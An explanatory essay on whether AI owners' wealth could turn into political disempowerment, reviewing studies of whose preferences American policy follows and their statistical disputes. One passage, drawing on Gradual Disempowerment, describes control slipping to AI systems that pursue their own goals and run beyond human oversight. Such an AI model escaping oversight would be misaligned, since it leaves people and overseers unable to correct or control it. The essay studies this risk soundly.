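# Unequal political responsiveness and AI wealth concentration: could owners' influence become political disempowerment?

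## The argument and the terms it depends on

Unequal political responsiveness means that a government acts more readily on the wishes of some citizens than on those of others. Political scientists have studied it mostly by income, comparing what richer and poorer people say they want in opinion surveys with what became law. In the best-known work of this kind, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that American policy follows the affluent, but other researchers dispute this finding.

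If AI systems take over much of the work that people are now paid to do, the income from that work may go to whoever owns the systems and the machines they run on, and those owners may gain political power as a result. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, warns that AI may worsen the concentration of wealth and power until only a façade of democracy is left. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several ways a few people could come to make every important decision. Someone might use AI to seize a government, or to make it harder for most people to understand what is going on. Or some people might grow so rich that they can influence existing institutions or bypass them.

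The fear about AI's owners concerns that last, economic route. As a chain of reasoning it has five premises:

1. AI moves income and wealth to owners, meaning people with large stakes in AI companies and in the capital those companies run on.
2. Wealth gives its holders influence over policy.
3. More concentrated wealth gives more unequal influence.
4. Automation weakens the leverage citizens hold besides their votes. Leverage is whatever they can withhold from a state or its elites, such as work, taxes, military service or obedience.
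5. The result feeds on itself and becomes hard to reverse.

### What kind of evidence bears on each premise

That AI will move income and wealth to owners is a forecast, so support for it has to come from economic models, from how earlier automation divided its gains, and from records of who owns what. In the model in *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022), automation raises the return on wealth, so people who already hold capital gain relative to others, apart from any change in the gap between high and low wages. Even if competition passed the profits of AI developers on to chip makers or to businesses that use AI, those profits would still go to owners of capital, as the LessWrong essay *Extreme power concentration* points out (the 80,000 Hours profile of the same title is a separate work). The size of the shift is much harder to estimate. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper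 on legal liability for AI agents, treats where the gains will go as a hard question that depends on elasticities (how strongly buyers and sellers react to prices) in several markets at once. Governments could also tax and redistribute the gains.

Researchers can study whether wealth now gives influence over policy by comparing surveys with laws and by examining records of donations, lobbying and legislators' votes. *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want*, a contribution to a 2026 debate among political scientists, argues that statistical studies of responsiveness are liable to make democratic government look fairer than it is, because they leave out hard-to-measure forms of capture by powerful groups. That is a good reason to be wary of a finding of equal influence, but a claim of unequal influence still needs its own evidence.

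Even if wealth gives influence, influence need not become more unequal as wealth becomes more concentrated. The rich might owe their influence to things that do not grow with their fortunes, such as voting regularly or moving in the same social circles as politicians. Or money might buy a good deal of influence up to some point and very little beyond it. One can test this by comparing how much policy favors the rich in places and periods with more and less inequality.

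The premise about citizens' leverage rests on history. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states have served their people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. To show what happens when that need weakens, they use the example of the rentier state, which lives mainly on oil income or other rents and depends much less on its people's work. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar idea "the intelligence curse". According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), they took the name from the "resource curse", the hypothesis that states rich in natural resources tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties. The LessWrong essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* traces citizens' leverage to industrial workplaces, where large numbers of workers could organise and strike, and to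 modern states' reliance on taxes and on sacrifice in war. It also notes that scholars have no single accepted theory of which of these developments caused democracy. The evidence is therefore an analogy based on disputed history, and it can't yet be tested directly because no country has automated most of its work.

There is even less support for the premise that the result reinforces itself. The reasoning is that owners can use their influence to secure laws that protect or enlarge their wealth, and then use that wealth to gain more influence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that if most income came from capital and land, and nobody redistributed it, people with neither would find it increasingly hard to regain relative influence through work. "Hard to reverse" is still a weaker claim than "permanent". For permanence, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires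 that people have lost their influence and that no realistic means of restoring it remain.

The claims about money and policy could all be true while the claims about leverage and irreversibility are false. AI could make its owners far richer and legislators far more attentive to them while employers still need staff, the government still needs taxpayers, and a party that promises to tax AI profits can still win an election and do it. Politics would then be more unequal than it is now, perhaps much more, but a majority could still change it. *How to Count AIs* takes roughly this view of the future, predicting that people will "retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI".

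Ordinary people could also lose political leverage without wealth becoming concentrated. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, distinguishes two dangers that writers often conflate. In the first, a few AI companies dominate the economy and turn their market power into political power, which requires that they stay protected from competitors. In the second, elites stop depending on ordinary people's labour, which Carvalho notes requires no such protection. If dozens of rival firms sold cheap AI, profits would be spread more widely, but employers and governments could still manage with fewer people. Antitrust law could therefore prevent the concentration of wealth without preventing the loss of leverage.

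### Congruence, responsiveness and influence

Much of the dispute over whether policy follows the rich comes from three words that sound alike. A small invented case separates them.

Suppose a legislature votes on ten proposals and always does what the rich want. The rich favour five and oppose five. The poor agree with them on eight. Of the other two, the rich want only the first and the poor want only the second. The poor then get their way on eight of the ten proposals, even though no legislator considered their opinion, and the same laws would pass if the poor changed their minds about all ten.

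Congruence is how often or how closely policy outcomes match what a group wants, whatever the cause. In the example, it is 80% for the poor and 100% for the rich. Influence is the causal effect of a group's preferences on policy, with other groups' preferences held fixed. The poor in the example have no influence. They get policies they want because a more influential group wants them too, which is called coincidental representation.

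Policy responsiveness is how much the chance that a policy is adopted rises as a group's support for it rises. Researchers estimate it from an equation that Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, gives in its standard form:

policy = α + β × preferences + e

The term e stands for everything else that affects policy. The intercept, α, is the level of policy expected when the measure of preferences is zero. The slope, β, is the responsiveness. If the cases studied are proposals that either pass or fail, a slope of 0.5 means that a 10-percentage-point increase in public support is associated with a 5-point increase in the probability of passage. A slope of zero means that support makes no difference to a proposal's chances, and the intercept is then every proposal's chance of passing.

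Of the ten proposals, the poor favour five, and four of those pass, a rate of 0.8. They oppose the other five, and one of those passes, a rate of 0.2. If their preference is scored 1 when they favour a proposal and 0 when they oppose it, the intercept is 0.2 and the slope is 0.8 minus 0.2, or 0.6. A researcher who looked only at the poor would conclude that the government responds strongly to them, when it actually ignores them.

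The remedy is to put both groups into one equation:

policy = α + β₁ × preferences of the rich + β₂ × preferences of the poor + e

Now the slope for the rich comes out at 1 and the slope for the poor at 0, which is correct. Only the two contested proposals make this possible, because rich and poor want the same thing on the other eight, and no statistical method can tell from those which group the legislators were following. In real surveys, rich and poor also agree on many proposals, and the results contain sampling error as well. Many researchers have therefore concentrated on proposals with a preference gap, which they usually define as a difference of more than 10 percentage points between two groups' support.

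Even an equation that includes every income group cannot by itself establish influence. Legislators may independently hold views similar to those of the rich. A foreign threat may raise both the defence budget and public support for military spending, without either causing the other. Opinion may also follow policy, as when people grow fond of a welfare programme they have lived with for decades. How strongly the slopes support a claim of influence depends on which other explanations the researcher has ruled out.

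Congruence and influence can move in opposite directions. Suppose rich and poor instead disagree on four proposals out of ten, and legislators side with the poor on one of the four because the poor want it. The poor now get their way on seven proposals instead of eight, but they have gained some influence, which they lacked before.

A high slope does not guarantee a close match between policy and preferences either. In *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, Matsusaka (2025) imagines a minimum wage of $11 when citizens want $10. Citizens then decide they want $11. A government that responds dollar for dollar raises the wage to $12 and is again a dollar too high, while a government that does nothing is now exactly right. In terms of the equation, the responsive government has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 1, so its minimum wage is always a dollar above what people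 want. The inactive government has a slope of 0. Matsusaka concludes that responsiveness has no necessary connection to representation, if representation means that officials do what their constituents would have done. That is correct under this definition, but someone who cares about power will still want to know whether the government changed its policy because citizens changed their minds.

Congruence is hard to measure because policy and preferences must be on the same scale, and pollsters seldom ask how much of a policy people want. A respondent who supports a $12 minimum wage might prefer $15, or might accept $12 only as an improvement on the current minimum. The slope appeals to researchers partly because they can estimate it without knowing which is true.

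Researchers have long used "congruence" and "responsiveness" inconsistently. Enns points out that Warren Miller and Donald Stokes, whose 1963 study of Congress was among the first of its kind, used "congruence" for what researchers now call responsiveness. More recently, Ryan (2026), in *A forum on representation and responsiveness in public policy*, introduces an essay by Christopher Wlezien with "policy responsiveness" in its title but describes its conclusion as one about congruence. Two scholars can therefore appear to disagree about the facts when one is counting how often people get what they want and the other is estimating whose wishes influence the law.

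The argument about AI is mainly about influence, but coincidental representation also matters, because it lasts only as long as the poor happen to want what the rich want. Suppose a legislature follows the rich on everything, and AI gives the rich new interests, so that they and the poor agree on three proposals out of ten instead of eight. The poor's success rate would fall from 80% to 30% with no change in anyone's influence. People could experience this as a sudden loss of democracy, even though only the agreement between rich and poor had changed. How far the interests of AI's owners will differ from everyone else's therefore matters as much as how much control they gain over policy.

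### Income, wealth and who counts as rich

The argument about AI concerns wealth, but most research on responsiveness sorts people by income. Income is what a person receives over a year, and wealth is what a person owns. Someone who has a billion dollars in AI shares and sells none of them may report a modest income.

How much concentrated ownership of capital adds to income inequality depends on the share of national income that capital earns. Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that two firms produce 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, but this adds very little to income inequality because carrots bring in so little of the country's income. Likewise, concentrated ownership of capital makes incomes very unequal only if capital earns a large share of all income. In developed countries, that share has historically moved between 20 and 40 percent. The rest is the labour share,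 the part paid for work. If AI reduced the labour share, incomes would grow more unequal even if everyone's share of the capital stock stayed the same. Trammell adds that concentrated capital, unlike concentrated carrot production, would be a worry for its political and military power even if it did not produce much income inequality.

"The rich" also covers people with very little in common. In most responsiveness studies, the top group is the affluent, people near the 90th percentile of income. Enns puts a family's annual income at that percentile at just over $155,000 in 2022 and gives the example of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. The very rich are multimillionaires and billionaires, and a national opinion survey of one or two thousand people will include hardly any of them. Enns notes that some of their political networks can require yearly donations larger than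 an affluent family's entire income. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they attributed to the affluent belonged to a small number of truly wealthy people within that group, but they could not test this with their data.

Owners of AI are a still narrower group. Many of the very rich made their money in other businesses, some of which AI may ruin. A teacher whose pension fund holds shares in an AI company gains a little when the shares rise but has no practical say in what the company does with its money. Using studies of the affluent to judge the political power of AI's owners requires assuming that the very rich resemble the affluent in what they want or how they get it, and that AI's owners resemble the rest of the very rich. Either assumption could be wrong, and the error could understate or overstate the owners' power. Owners with a direct stake in AI law may be far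 more politically active than the average billionaire, or they may be so divided that their efforts cancel out.

### Power over people, held by people or by machines

Carvalho frames the political problem as a question of who controls those who control the AI, which assumes that someone does control it. The argument about owners makes the same assumption. So does the LessWrong essay *Extreme power concentration*, which supposes for the sake of discussion that AI systems reliably do what their operators want. The danger it describes comes from that obedience. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, since soldiers can refuse orders and officials can stall, but AI agents might be far more loyal.

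Kulveit and colleagues also worry about power passing to AI systems themselves. Companies and governments could delegate one decision after another because the systems decide faster and better, until the work ran at a speed and scale that nobody could oversee. This could happen without anyone planning it, and the owners would lose control along with everybody else. Losing control to AI systems and being dominated by their owners call for different remedies. Better methods of making AI obey protect people against systems that pursue their own goals, but not against an owner who gives bad orders, and they may make such an owner stronger. Domination by owners could also lead to loss of control to AI, if owners who no longer needed anyone else's cooperation handed their own decisions to systems they could not understand.

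Disempowerment can be relative or absolute, whoever or whatever gains the power. People who are relatively disempowered lose influence over collective decisions but remain materially well off. Disempowerment becomes absolute when they lose so much influence that even their basic needs and freedoms are no longer secure.

Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that grows quickly, in which people live comfortably on dividends or a basic income, crime falls and public services improve. Elections could still be held on schedule. To detect the loss, an observer would have to check whether policy still changed when citizens changed their minds, because neither income figures nor the electoral calendar would show it.

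## The finding that American policy follows the affluent

In *Affluence and Influence*, Gilens (2012) examined whose wishes American policy follows. He compiled data on what richer and poorer people thought of 1,779 proposed changes to federal policy, and what became of each proposal. Much of the argument since then has been about how to interpret his data.

### How Gilens built his data

Gilens and his assistants collected 1,923 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 that asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific change the federal government could make. They left out questions with no breakdown of answers by income, questions about constitutional amendments or Supreme Court rulings, and questions about changes the government had made only in part.

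Because pollsters grouped incomes differently across surveys, Gilens fitted a curve relating income to support for each question. He used it to estimate support among the poor, the middle and the affluent, defined as people at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles. In 2012 those percentiles were household incomes of about $12,200, $51,000 and $146,000. He checked the method on 451 questions from the 1980s that used identical income brackets, and the estimates differed from the actual answers by about 2 percentage points on average.

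The assistants then searched news reports, government records and Congressional Quarterly's publications to see whether the government had made each change within four years of the survey. It had made 588 of them, about a third. Even among the 240 proposals that at least 80 percent of respondents favoured, the government adopted only 48 percent. The American system has a strong bias toward the status quo because a minority can block a change at many points.

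Recording each outcome as yes or no loses some information. The political scientist Larry Bartels gave an example in Boston Review. Majorities at all income levels supported the 2001 tax cut, so Gilens treats it as a case of responsive government, but polls also suggested that most people would have preferred smaller cuts that favoured the rich less. Some decisions also appear in the data several times. At least nine questions concern NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, and each counts as a separate success for the affluent.

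Gilens first estimated responsiveness for each income group separately. Because adoption is a yes-or-no outcome, he used logistic regression, which works with odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not):

ln(odds of adoption) = α + β × ln(odds of support)

The slope, β, was 0.31 for the poor, 0.37 for the middle and 0.49 for the affluent. These slopes mean that when support among the poor rises from 20 to 80 percent, the predicted chance of adoption rises from 23 to 41 percent. The same rise in support among the affluent increases it from 17 to 45 percent.

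That difference is moderate, and it doesn't show who has influence, because the slope for the poor might result entirely from their agreement with the affluent. Gilens therefore looked separately at proposals on which the two groups' support differed by more than 10 points. On these, the slope was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. On proposals where the middle and the affluent differed by more than 10 points, the slope was −0.01 for the middle and 0.47 for the affluent. Enns has since argued that selecting proposals this way distorts the slopes, which makes analyses of the full data more important.

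### Putting the groups into one equation

Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), used all 1,779 proposals to estimate the influence of average citizens, the affluent and organised interest groups together. They used people at the median income to represent average citizens. Their list of interest groups started with *Fortune*'s lists of the most powerful lobbies, to which they added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. They compared the number of groups for and against each proposal, giving less weight to each additional group on the same side.

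They scaled all three measures from 0 to 1 and estimated a slope for each, first alone and then controlling for the other two.

| Whose preferences | Slope when alone | Slope in the joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Each slope has a standard error, a measure of its statistical uncertainty, of 0.08 or 0.09. Average citizens appear to have considerable influence when their preferences are analysed alone, but almost all of it disappears once the analysis includes the preferences of the affluent. With the other measures held at neutral, a proposal that one in five affluent people favoured had about an 18 percent chance of adoption, and one that four in five favoured had about a 45 percent chance. The chance stayed at around 30 percent whether average citizens strongly opposed or strongly supported a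 proposal.

Gilens had already run a similar regression that included all three income groups but not interest groups. The slope was 0.51 for the affluent, 0.08 for the middle-income group and −0.10 for the poor, and he could not distinguish the last two from zero.

Interest groups also influenced policy, mostly independently of the affluent. Affluent people's preferences were almost uncorrelated with business groups' positions, perhaps because affluent individuals tend to want less government spending while particular industries lobby for more. When Gilens and Page split the groups by type, the slope relating groups' positions to policy was 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for mass-membership groups. A single business group had no more influence than a single mass-membership group, but about twice as many business groups took part on each issue. Owners of AI companies could influence policy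 both as rich individuals and through their firms' lobbyists.

The three measures together account for only about 7 percent of the variation in which proposals passed. Their estimated effects could still be correct, and Gilens and Page suggest that better measures of the wealthy and of interest groups would explain more. But most of what decides whether a proposal becomes law lies outside their model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the affluent dominate policy, though some news coverage presented these results as evidence that America is an oligarchy.

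### Votes in the Senate

Bartels had come to a similar conclusion from legislators' votes. In *Economic Inequality and Political Representation*, he tested what scholars of political participation had mostly assumed, that people who are less active in politics also get less from their representatives. He found that senators represented rich constituents much better than poor ones, and that the poorest third of the population had no representation. In the House, however, he could not rule out equal responsiveness to all income groups.

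The Senate result has not held up well. Bhatti and Erikson (2008), in *How Poorly are the Poor Represented in the US Senate?*, corrected a problem with its survey weights, the adjustments that make a sample resemble the population. According to Enns, they also repeated the analysis on two other datasets with much larger samples and found no evidence that senators responded differently to different income groups.

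Bhatti and Erikson wrote that they had found nothing that directly contradicted Bartels. If rich and poor constituents in a state hold similar views, even a large sample may not show which group a senator follows. Their work removes a reason to believe that senators ignore the poor, but does not show that they treat everyone equally.

Party may also explain part of what looks like the influence of income. A senator who votes as rich constituents wish may simply be voting with the party. In *The Party or the Purse?*, Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019) estimated the effects of income and party together for 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015, and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent.

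### How correlated opinions can mislead

The difficulty Bhatti and Erikson described also affects the joint model. Across the proposals Gilens studied, support among middle-income Americans has a correlation of 0.94 with support among the affluent, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together. The correlation between the poor and the affluent is 0.84.

When two groups' opinions rarely diverge, estimates of their separate influence become less certain. A correlation of r between two predictors multiplies the standard errors of their slopes by

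1 / √(1 − r²)

Because the two groups' opinions correlate at 0.94, the standard errors are nearly three times as large as they would be if the opinions were uncorrelated. This makes it hard to tell which group has influence, but it does not bias the estimates toward either one.

If surveys measure one group's opinions more accurately than another's, a regression can overstate that group's influence. Suppose that the middle and the affluent have equal influence, each with a true slope of 0.5, and that their real opinions correlate at 0.94. The survey measures the affluent perfectly but adds random error to the middle's opinions, with a variance one-tenth as large as the real variation. On average, a regression would then give the middle a slope of 0.27 and the affluent a slope of 0.72. It would attribute some of the middle's influence to the affluent, because the affluent's opinions help predict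 the middle's real opinions, which the survey measures imprecisely.

Gilens checked for this by comparing differently worded questions about the same proposal, and found very similar amounts of error at each income level. That is reassuring, because equal amounts of independent error in each group's answers would make the groups' slopes look more alike than they are.

Error that the groups share is harder to deal with. A slanted question may raise support among both rich and poor, which makes their opinions look more similar than they are. Gilens and Page used 116 sets of questions that covered the same subject in the same year to estimate that shared error produced 17 percent of the covariance (the extent to which two measures vary together) between the middle's and the affluent's measured support. Removing it lowered the correlation from 0.94 to 0.78. Their slopes of 0.03 and 0.76 come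 from this adjusted data. Without an adjustment, the joint regression gives implausible slopes.

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien doubt that anyone can tell whether the two groups' measured preferences overlap because of shared measurement errors or because the groups agree. If the groups agree, Gilens and Page subtracted real agreement and made them look more different than they are.

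One critic tested the joint model on 2,500 simulated datasets. The predictors were as closely correlated as in the adjusted data, and the middle's true slope was set at 0.41, over half that of the affluent. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the regression still estimated the middle's slope as near zero. If that were a fair test, the middle's influence could easily be substantial despite the published estimate of 0.03.

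Gilens replied that the problem was how the critic had made the artificial data. The critic had set the slopes for a continuous outcome and then converted it to a yes-or-no one, which lowered the middle's slope from 0.41 to 0.30. The critic had also kept only datasets in which each predictor, taken alone, had about the same slope as in the real data, which excluded about 47,500 of the 50,000. In the remaining datasets, the middle's slope averaged only 0.11. When Gilens reran the simulation without these two steps, the estimate was near zero less than 1 percent of the time.

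Gilens has the stronger argument here, because the critic had mostly kept datasets in which chance made the middle class's influence look weak. But Gilens's rerun also assumed that the adjusted correlation of 0.78 was correct, so it doesn't resolve the objection that the adjustment itself was wrong, and the figure of 0.03 is only as reliable as that adjustment.

### Counting who wins

Counting how often each group gets its way avoids the adjustment. Gilens and Page wrote that majorities of citizens "generally lose" when they disagree with economic elites or organised interests. Branham and colleagues checked this for middle-income and affluent Americans, using the same 1,779 proposals. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of them, or almost 90 percent. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times (53 percent) and the middle-income group 87 times (47 percent).

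An even split is the wrong baseline for judging this near-tie, because most proposals fail and the middle more often favoured the status quo. The middle opposed 107 of the 185 proposals and favoured 78, and the government adopted 60. If the government had ignored both groups and adopted the same share of the proposals the middle opposed as of those it favoured, the middle would have won about 98 times and the affluent about 87. Instead, the affluent won about 98 times and the middle about 87.

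Adoption rates show the same advantage. The government adopted 37 percent of proposals that only the affluent favoured and 26 percent of those that only middle-income Americans favoured. Branham and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.05), but a two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.09. The 185 disagreements therefore suggest, but do not establish, a modest advantage for the affluent. Most of the disagreements were also mild. The two groups' support differed by 10.9 points on average, so in many cases a narrow majority of one group favoured a proposal that a narrow majority of the other opposed.

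An earlier version of the paper by Branham and colleagues also included the poor, and gave the results for every combination of majorities:

| Groups with a majority in favour | Proposals | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 546 | 24% |
| Poor only | 70 | 19% |
| Middle only | 24 | 38% |
| Affluent only | 91 | 38% |
| Poor and middle | 54 | 20% |
| Poor and affluent | 16 | 31% |
| Middle and affluent | 97 | 34% |
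| All three | 881 | 40% |

Proposals that only the affluent wanted passed 38 percent of the time, almost as often as proposals that everyone wanted. Proposals that the poor and the middle wanted but the affluent opposed passed 20 percent of the time, about as rarely as those that nobody wanted. This gap is larger than chance would usually produce, but it is one comparison picked from many and rests on few cases. When a majority of the poor was also in favour, the adoption rate was higher only if the middle and the affluent both wanted the proposal. In the other combinations it was lower, though some of those contain very few proposals.

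Most of the evidence for the influence of the affluent comes from proposals on which majorities of the middle and the affluent agreed, which are left out when counting how often each group wins a disagreement. Among proposals that both groups favoured, 44 percent passed if the affluent favoured them more strongly and 35 percent if the middle did. Among those that both opposed, 17 percent passed if the affluent opposed them more strongly and 28 percent if the middle did. When Branham and colleagues reran the joint model on only the 185 proposals on which the majorities disagreed, they could not distinguish either group's slope from zero. This could mean that neither group mattered, or that there were too few cases and the standard errors were too large to tell.

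The affluent got their way on 20 of the 35 economic disagreements and on a similar share of the rest, so they used their advantage for more than protecting their money. Some of their successes moved policy to the left. For example, a majority of the affluent favoured legalising the abortion pill RU-486, while a majority of the middle opposed legalisation, and the government approved the pill.

### Does it matter if the middle usually gets what it wants?

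In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns asked why middle-income voters would tolerate having no influence when they could help remove unresponsive politicians. He answered that they mostly get the same results as the affluent, even on proposals where the two groups' support differs by more than 10 points.

The reason is that both groups tend to rank proposals in the same order. In his example, 72 percent of the middle want more money for schools and 52 percent want a higher minimum wage, compared with 60 and 40 percent of the affluent. The gap is 12 points on each proposal, but both groups put schools first, so a government that listened to either group would be more likely to act on schools than on the minimum wage. In Gilens's data, the two groups' support correlates at 0.68 even on the proposals where they differ by more than 10 points.

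Enns then estimated what would have happened if the government had ignored the affluent and responded to the middle as strongly as Gilens thought it responded to the affluent. For about two-thirds of the proposals with large gaps, the predicted chance of adoption was within the margin of error of the prediction based on the affluent. That margin is wide, so this is a lenient test, but the predictions are close. In the school example, Enns's formula gives a 34 percent chance of adoption if the government follows the affluent and 40 percent if it follows the middle. The 12-point gap in support changes the chance of adoption very little because the government responds so weakly to anyone's opinion.

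Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that he had always distinguished getting one's way from having influence. He also denied that the middle got what it wanted often enough to be satisfied, and reported that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to see the policies they strongly favoured adopted. That comparison covers about 5 percent of the proposals, and only about 20 outcomes would have been different if the middle had done as well as the affluent on them. Those outcomes could still matter a great deal if they include the minimum wage, one of Gilens's examples.

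Enns and Gilens agree on more than their exchange suggests, because Enns's evidence concerns how satisfied middle-income Americans should be with policy, while Gilens's central claim concerns who causes it. The argument about AI depends mainly on what would happen if the interests of middle-income and affluent Americans diverged.

Suppose Congress considers a tax on AI profits to support people who lose their jobs, and four in five people favour it among both middle-income and affluent Americans. On Gilens and Page's estimates, the tax has about a 45 percent chance of adoption if interest groups are evenly divided. The affluent then come to depend on income from AI shares, and only one in five of them still favours the tax, while middle-income support stays the same. If Gilens and Page are right, the chance falls to about 18 percent. If legislators had instead been following middle-income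 people just as closely, it would stay at about 45 percent. While the two groups agreed, the tax would have had the same chance in either case, so middle-income people could not have learned from any survey which group legislators were following.

Strong partisans give some idea of such a separation. Enns examined self-described strong Democrats and strong Republicans in surveys from 1999 to 2002, when Republicans held much of the power in Washington. The correlation between the two groups' support was only 0.43. The slope was 0.79 for strong Republicans and 0.10 for strong Democrats. When Enns asked what would have happened if the government had followed strong Democrats instead, about three-quarters of the predictions for proposals with large gaps fell outside the margin of error. Strong Democrats no longer agreed with strong Republicans enough to get the policies they wanted by coincidence,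 and policy went against them.

But strong Democrats could hope to win the next election. The middle could do the same if one party took its side against the affluent, but not if the affluent had the same influence over both. *Are Democrats Really the Party of the Poor?*, a study of Senate votes, gives some reason to worry that they do. The more the rich disagreed with the poor, the better the rich fared relative to the poor, in a nearly one-to-one relationship. The pattern suggested that senators of both parties were highly attuned to what the rich wanted.

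Estimates from a period of broad agreement may also be a poor guide to a period of conflict. If Enns is right that middle-income people accept their position because they usually get what they want, a government that began to act against their wishes could provoke a kind of backlash that would not be expected in Gilens's data. AI might also divide people differently, because many affluent people live on salaries from professional work that it could replace. They may end up on the same side as middle-income people, against the owners.

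## What goes wrong when only disagreements are studied

Some of the most striking evidence that policy follows the affluent comes from proposals where support among the affluent and a poorer group differed by more than 10 points. Gilens kept 723 of his 1,779 proposals to compare the poor with the affluent, and 322 to compare the middle with the affluent. Enns argues that dropping the other proposals makes the affluent look more influential than they are and everyone else look less influential than they are.

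He attributes the distortion to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within separate sets of data disappears or reverses in the combined data.

### How pooling can hide a slope

Suppose that rich and poor always differ by 20 percentage points. The rich are keener on half of the proposals and the poor on the other half, and the government adopts them at these rates:

| Keener group | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Share adopted |
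|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Rich | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| Rich | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Poor | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Poor | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| Poor | 80% | 60% | 30% |

Within both the top three rows and the bottom three, adoption rises by 5 points for every 20-point rise in the poor's support, a slope of 0.25. But a single line fitted to all six rows slopes slightly downward.

Calculating that slope means multiplying each row's distance from average support (50 percent) by its distance from average adoption (35 percent), adding up the products, and dividing the total by the sum of the squared distances in support. The products add up to −200 for the poor and 1,000 for the rich, and the squared distances add up to 2,200 for either group, so the slope is −0.09 for the poor and 0.45 for the rich.

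The poor's slope comes out too low because their support is highest on proposals they like more than the rich do, and the government adopts those proposals less often. The rich's slope comes out too high because their support is highest on proposals they like more than the poor do, which the government adopts more often. A researcher who saw only the pooled slopes would conclude that the government follows the rich and slightly defies the poor.

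Keeping only proposals with large gaps makes this problem worse. If one group's support for a proposal is more than 10 points higher than another's, it must be above 10 percent, and if it is more than 10 points lower, it must be below 90 percent. The proposals a group supports more than the other group does and those it supports less therefore overlap much less in that group's levels of support than when small gaps are included. In Gilens's data, the affluent are also the more supportive group more often than the poor are, and proposals pass more often when the affluent are more supportive.

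### Three tests of the argument

Enns first tested whether equal influence could produce Gilens's results. He created 1,000 artificial datasets in which opinions had the same averages, ranges and covariance as in the real data. The opinions of the poor and the affluent had the same effect on policy, a slope of 0.164. To match the real data, he also gave proposals a higher chance of adoption when the affluent were keener. He then kept only proposals with large gaps and estimated each group's slope separately, as Gilens had done. The median estimates were −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, compared with Gilens's 0.02 and 0.46.

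Gilens's pattern therefore doesn't prove that the two slopes differ. But the simulation depends heavily on the higher chance of adoption that Enns built in, as the invented example shows. A government would produce exactly the adoption rates in the table if it gave each group a slope of 0.125 and added 20 points to a proposal's chances whenever the rich supported it more than the poor did. Without the extra 20 points, the pooled slope would be 0.18 for both groups, and their influence would correctly appear equal. Whether such a government treats rich and poor equally depends on why it adds the 20 points.

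For his second test, Enns removed proposals from the real data until support had the same distribution among proposals the affluent favored more than the poor did and among those they favored less. In the invented example, this means dropping the rows where the poor's support is 20 or 80 percent. The remaining four rows give a slope of 0.25, the same as within each set. In Gilens's data, this matching raised the poor's slope from 0.02 to 0.44 and lowered the affluent's from 0.46 to 0.31.

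Enns reports in the article's supplement that matching raised the slope for the middle-income group from −0.01 to 0.66, but it left only 166 of the 322 proposals. His error margins for the matched estimates are also too narrow, because they show how much an estimate varies with which surplus proposals the computer happens to drop and leave out ordinary sampling error.

The third test keeps all the proposals with large gaps and adds a variable to the equation, which Enns calls the group intercept:

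ln(odds of adoption) = α + β × ln(odds of support) + δ × G

G is 1 if the affluent are keener on the proposal and 0 if they are less keen, so δ measures how much better proposals do when they are keener. With this addition, the poor's slope rises from 0.02 to 0.33 and the affluent's falls from 0.46 to 0.31. The result for the middle is weaker, which matters because Gilens's best-known claim is about them. Their slope rises from −0.01 to 0.25, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.59, so the true slope could still be zero.

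Studies of men and women have the same problem. Kopkin and Roberts (2023) and Mathisen (2024) both used Gilens's data and kept only proposals on which men and women clearly differed. Kopkin and Roberts found that women's preferences had almost no relationship with policy, and Mathisen found a negative one. Enns considers these results implausible, since women are more than half the population and vote more than men. When he adds a group intercept, both estimates for women become clearly positive.

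### Why the corrected slopes don't show influence either

It would be tempting to read a slope of 0.33 for the poor as evidence that the government responds to them. Enns warns against this. He simulated governments that followed both groups equally, only the affluent or only the poor, and applied each correction to the results. These are the median slopes:

| Whom the government follows | Poor, matched | Affluent, matched | Poor, group intercept | Affluent, group intercept |
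|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Only the affluent | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Only the poor | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The estimates are almost the same whichever group has the influence. Among proposals that the same group supports more, the opinions of rich and poor still rise and fall together, so the slope estimated for each group includes the other's influence. Enns concludes that nobody can tell from these data which income groups policy responds to. This weakens the evidence that poor and middle-income people have no influence, but does not show that they have any.

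The joint model avoids Simpson's paradox because it uses all the proposals and includes the groups together. Its weakness is the adjustment for survey errors that the groups share. Without that adjustment, Gilens and Page's slopes are −0.93 for middle-income people and 1.66 for the affluent, which would mean the government acts against what middle-income people want.

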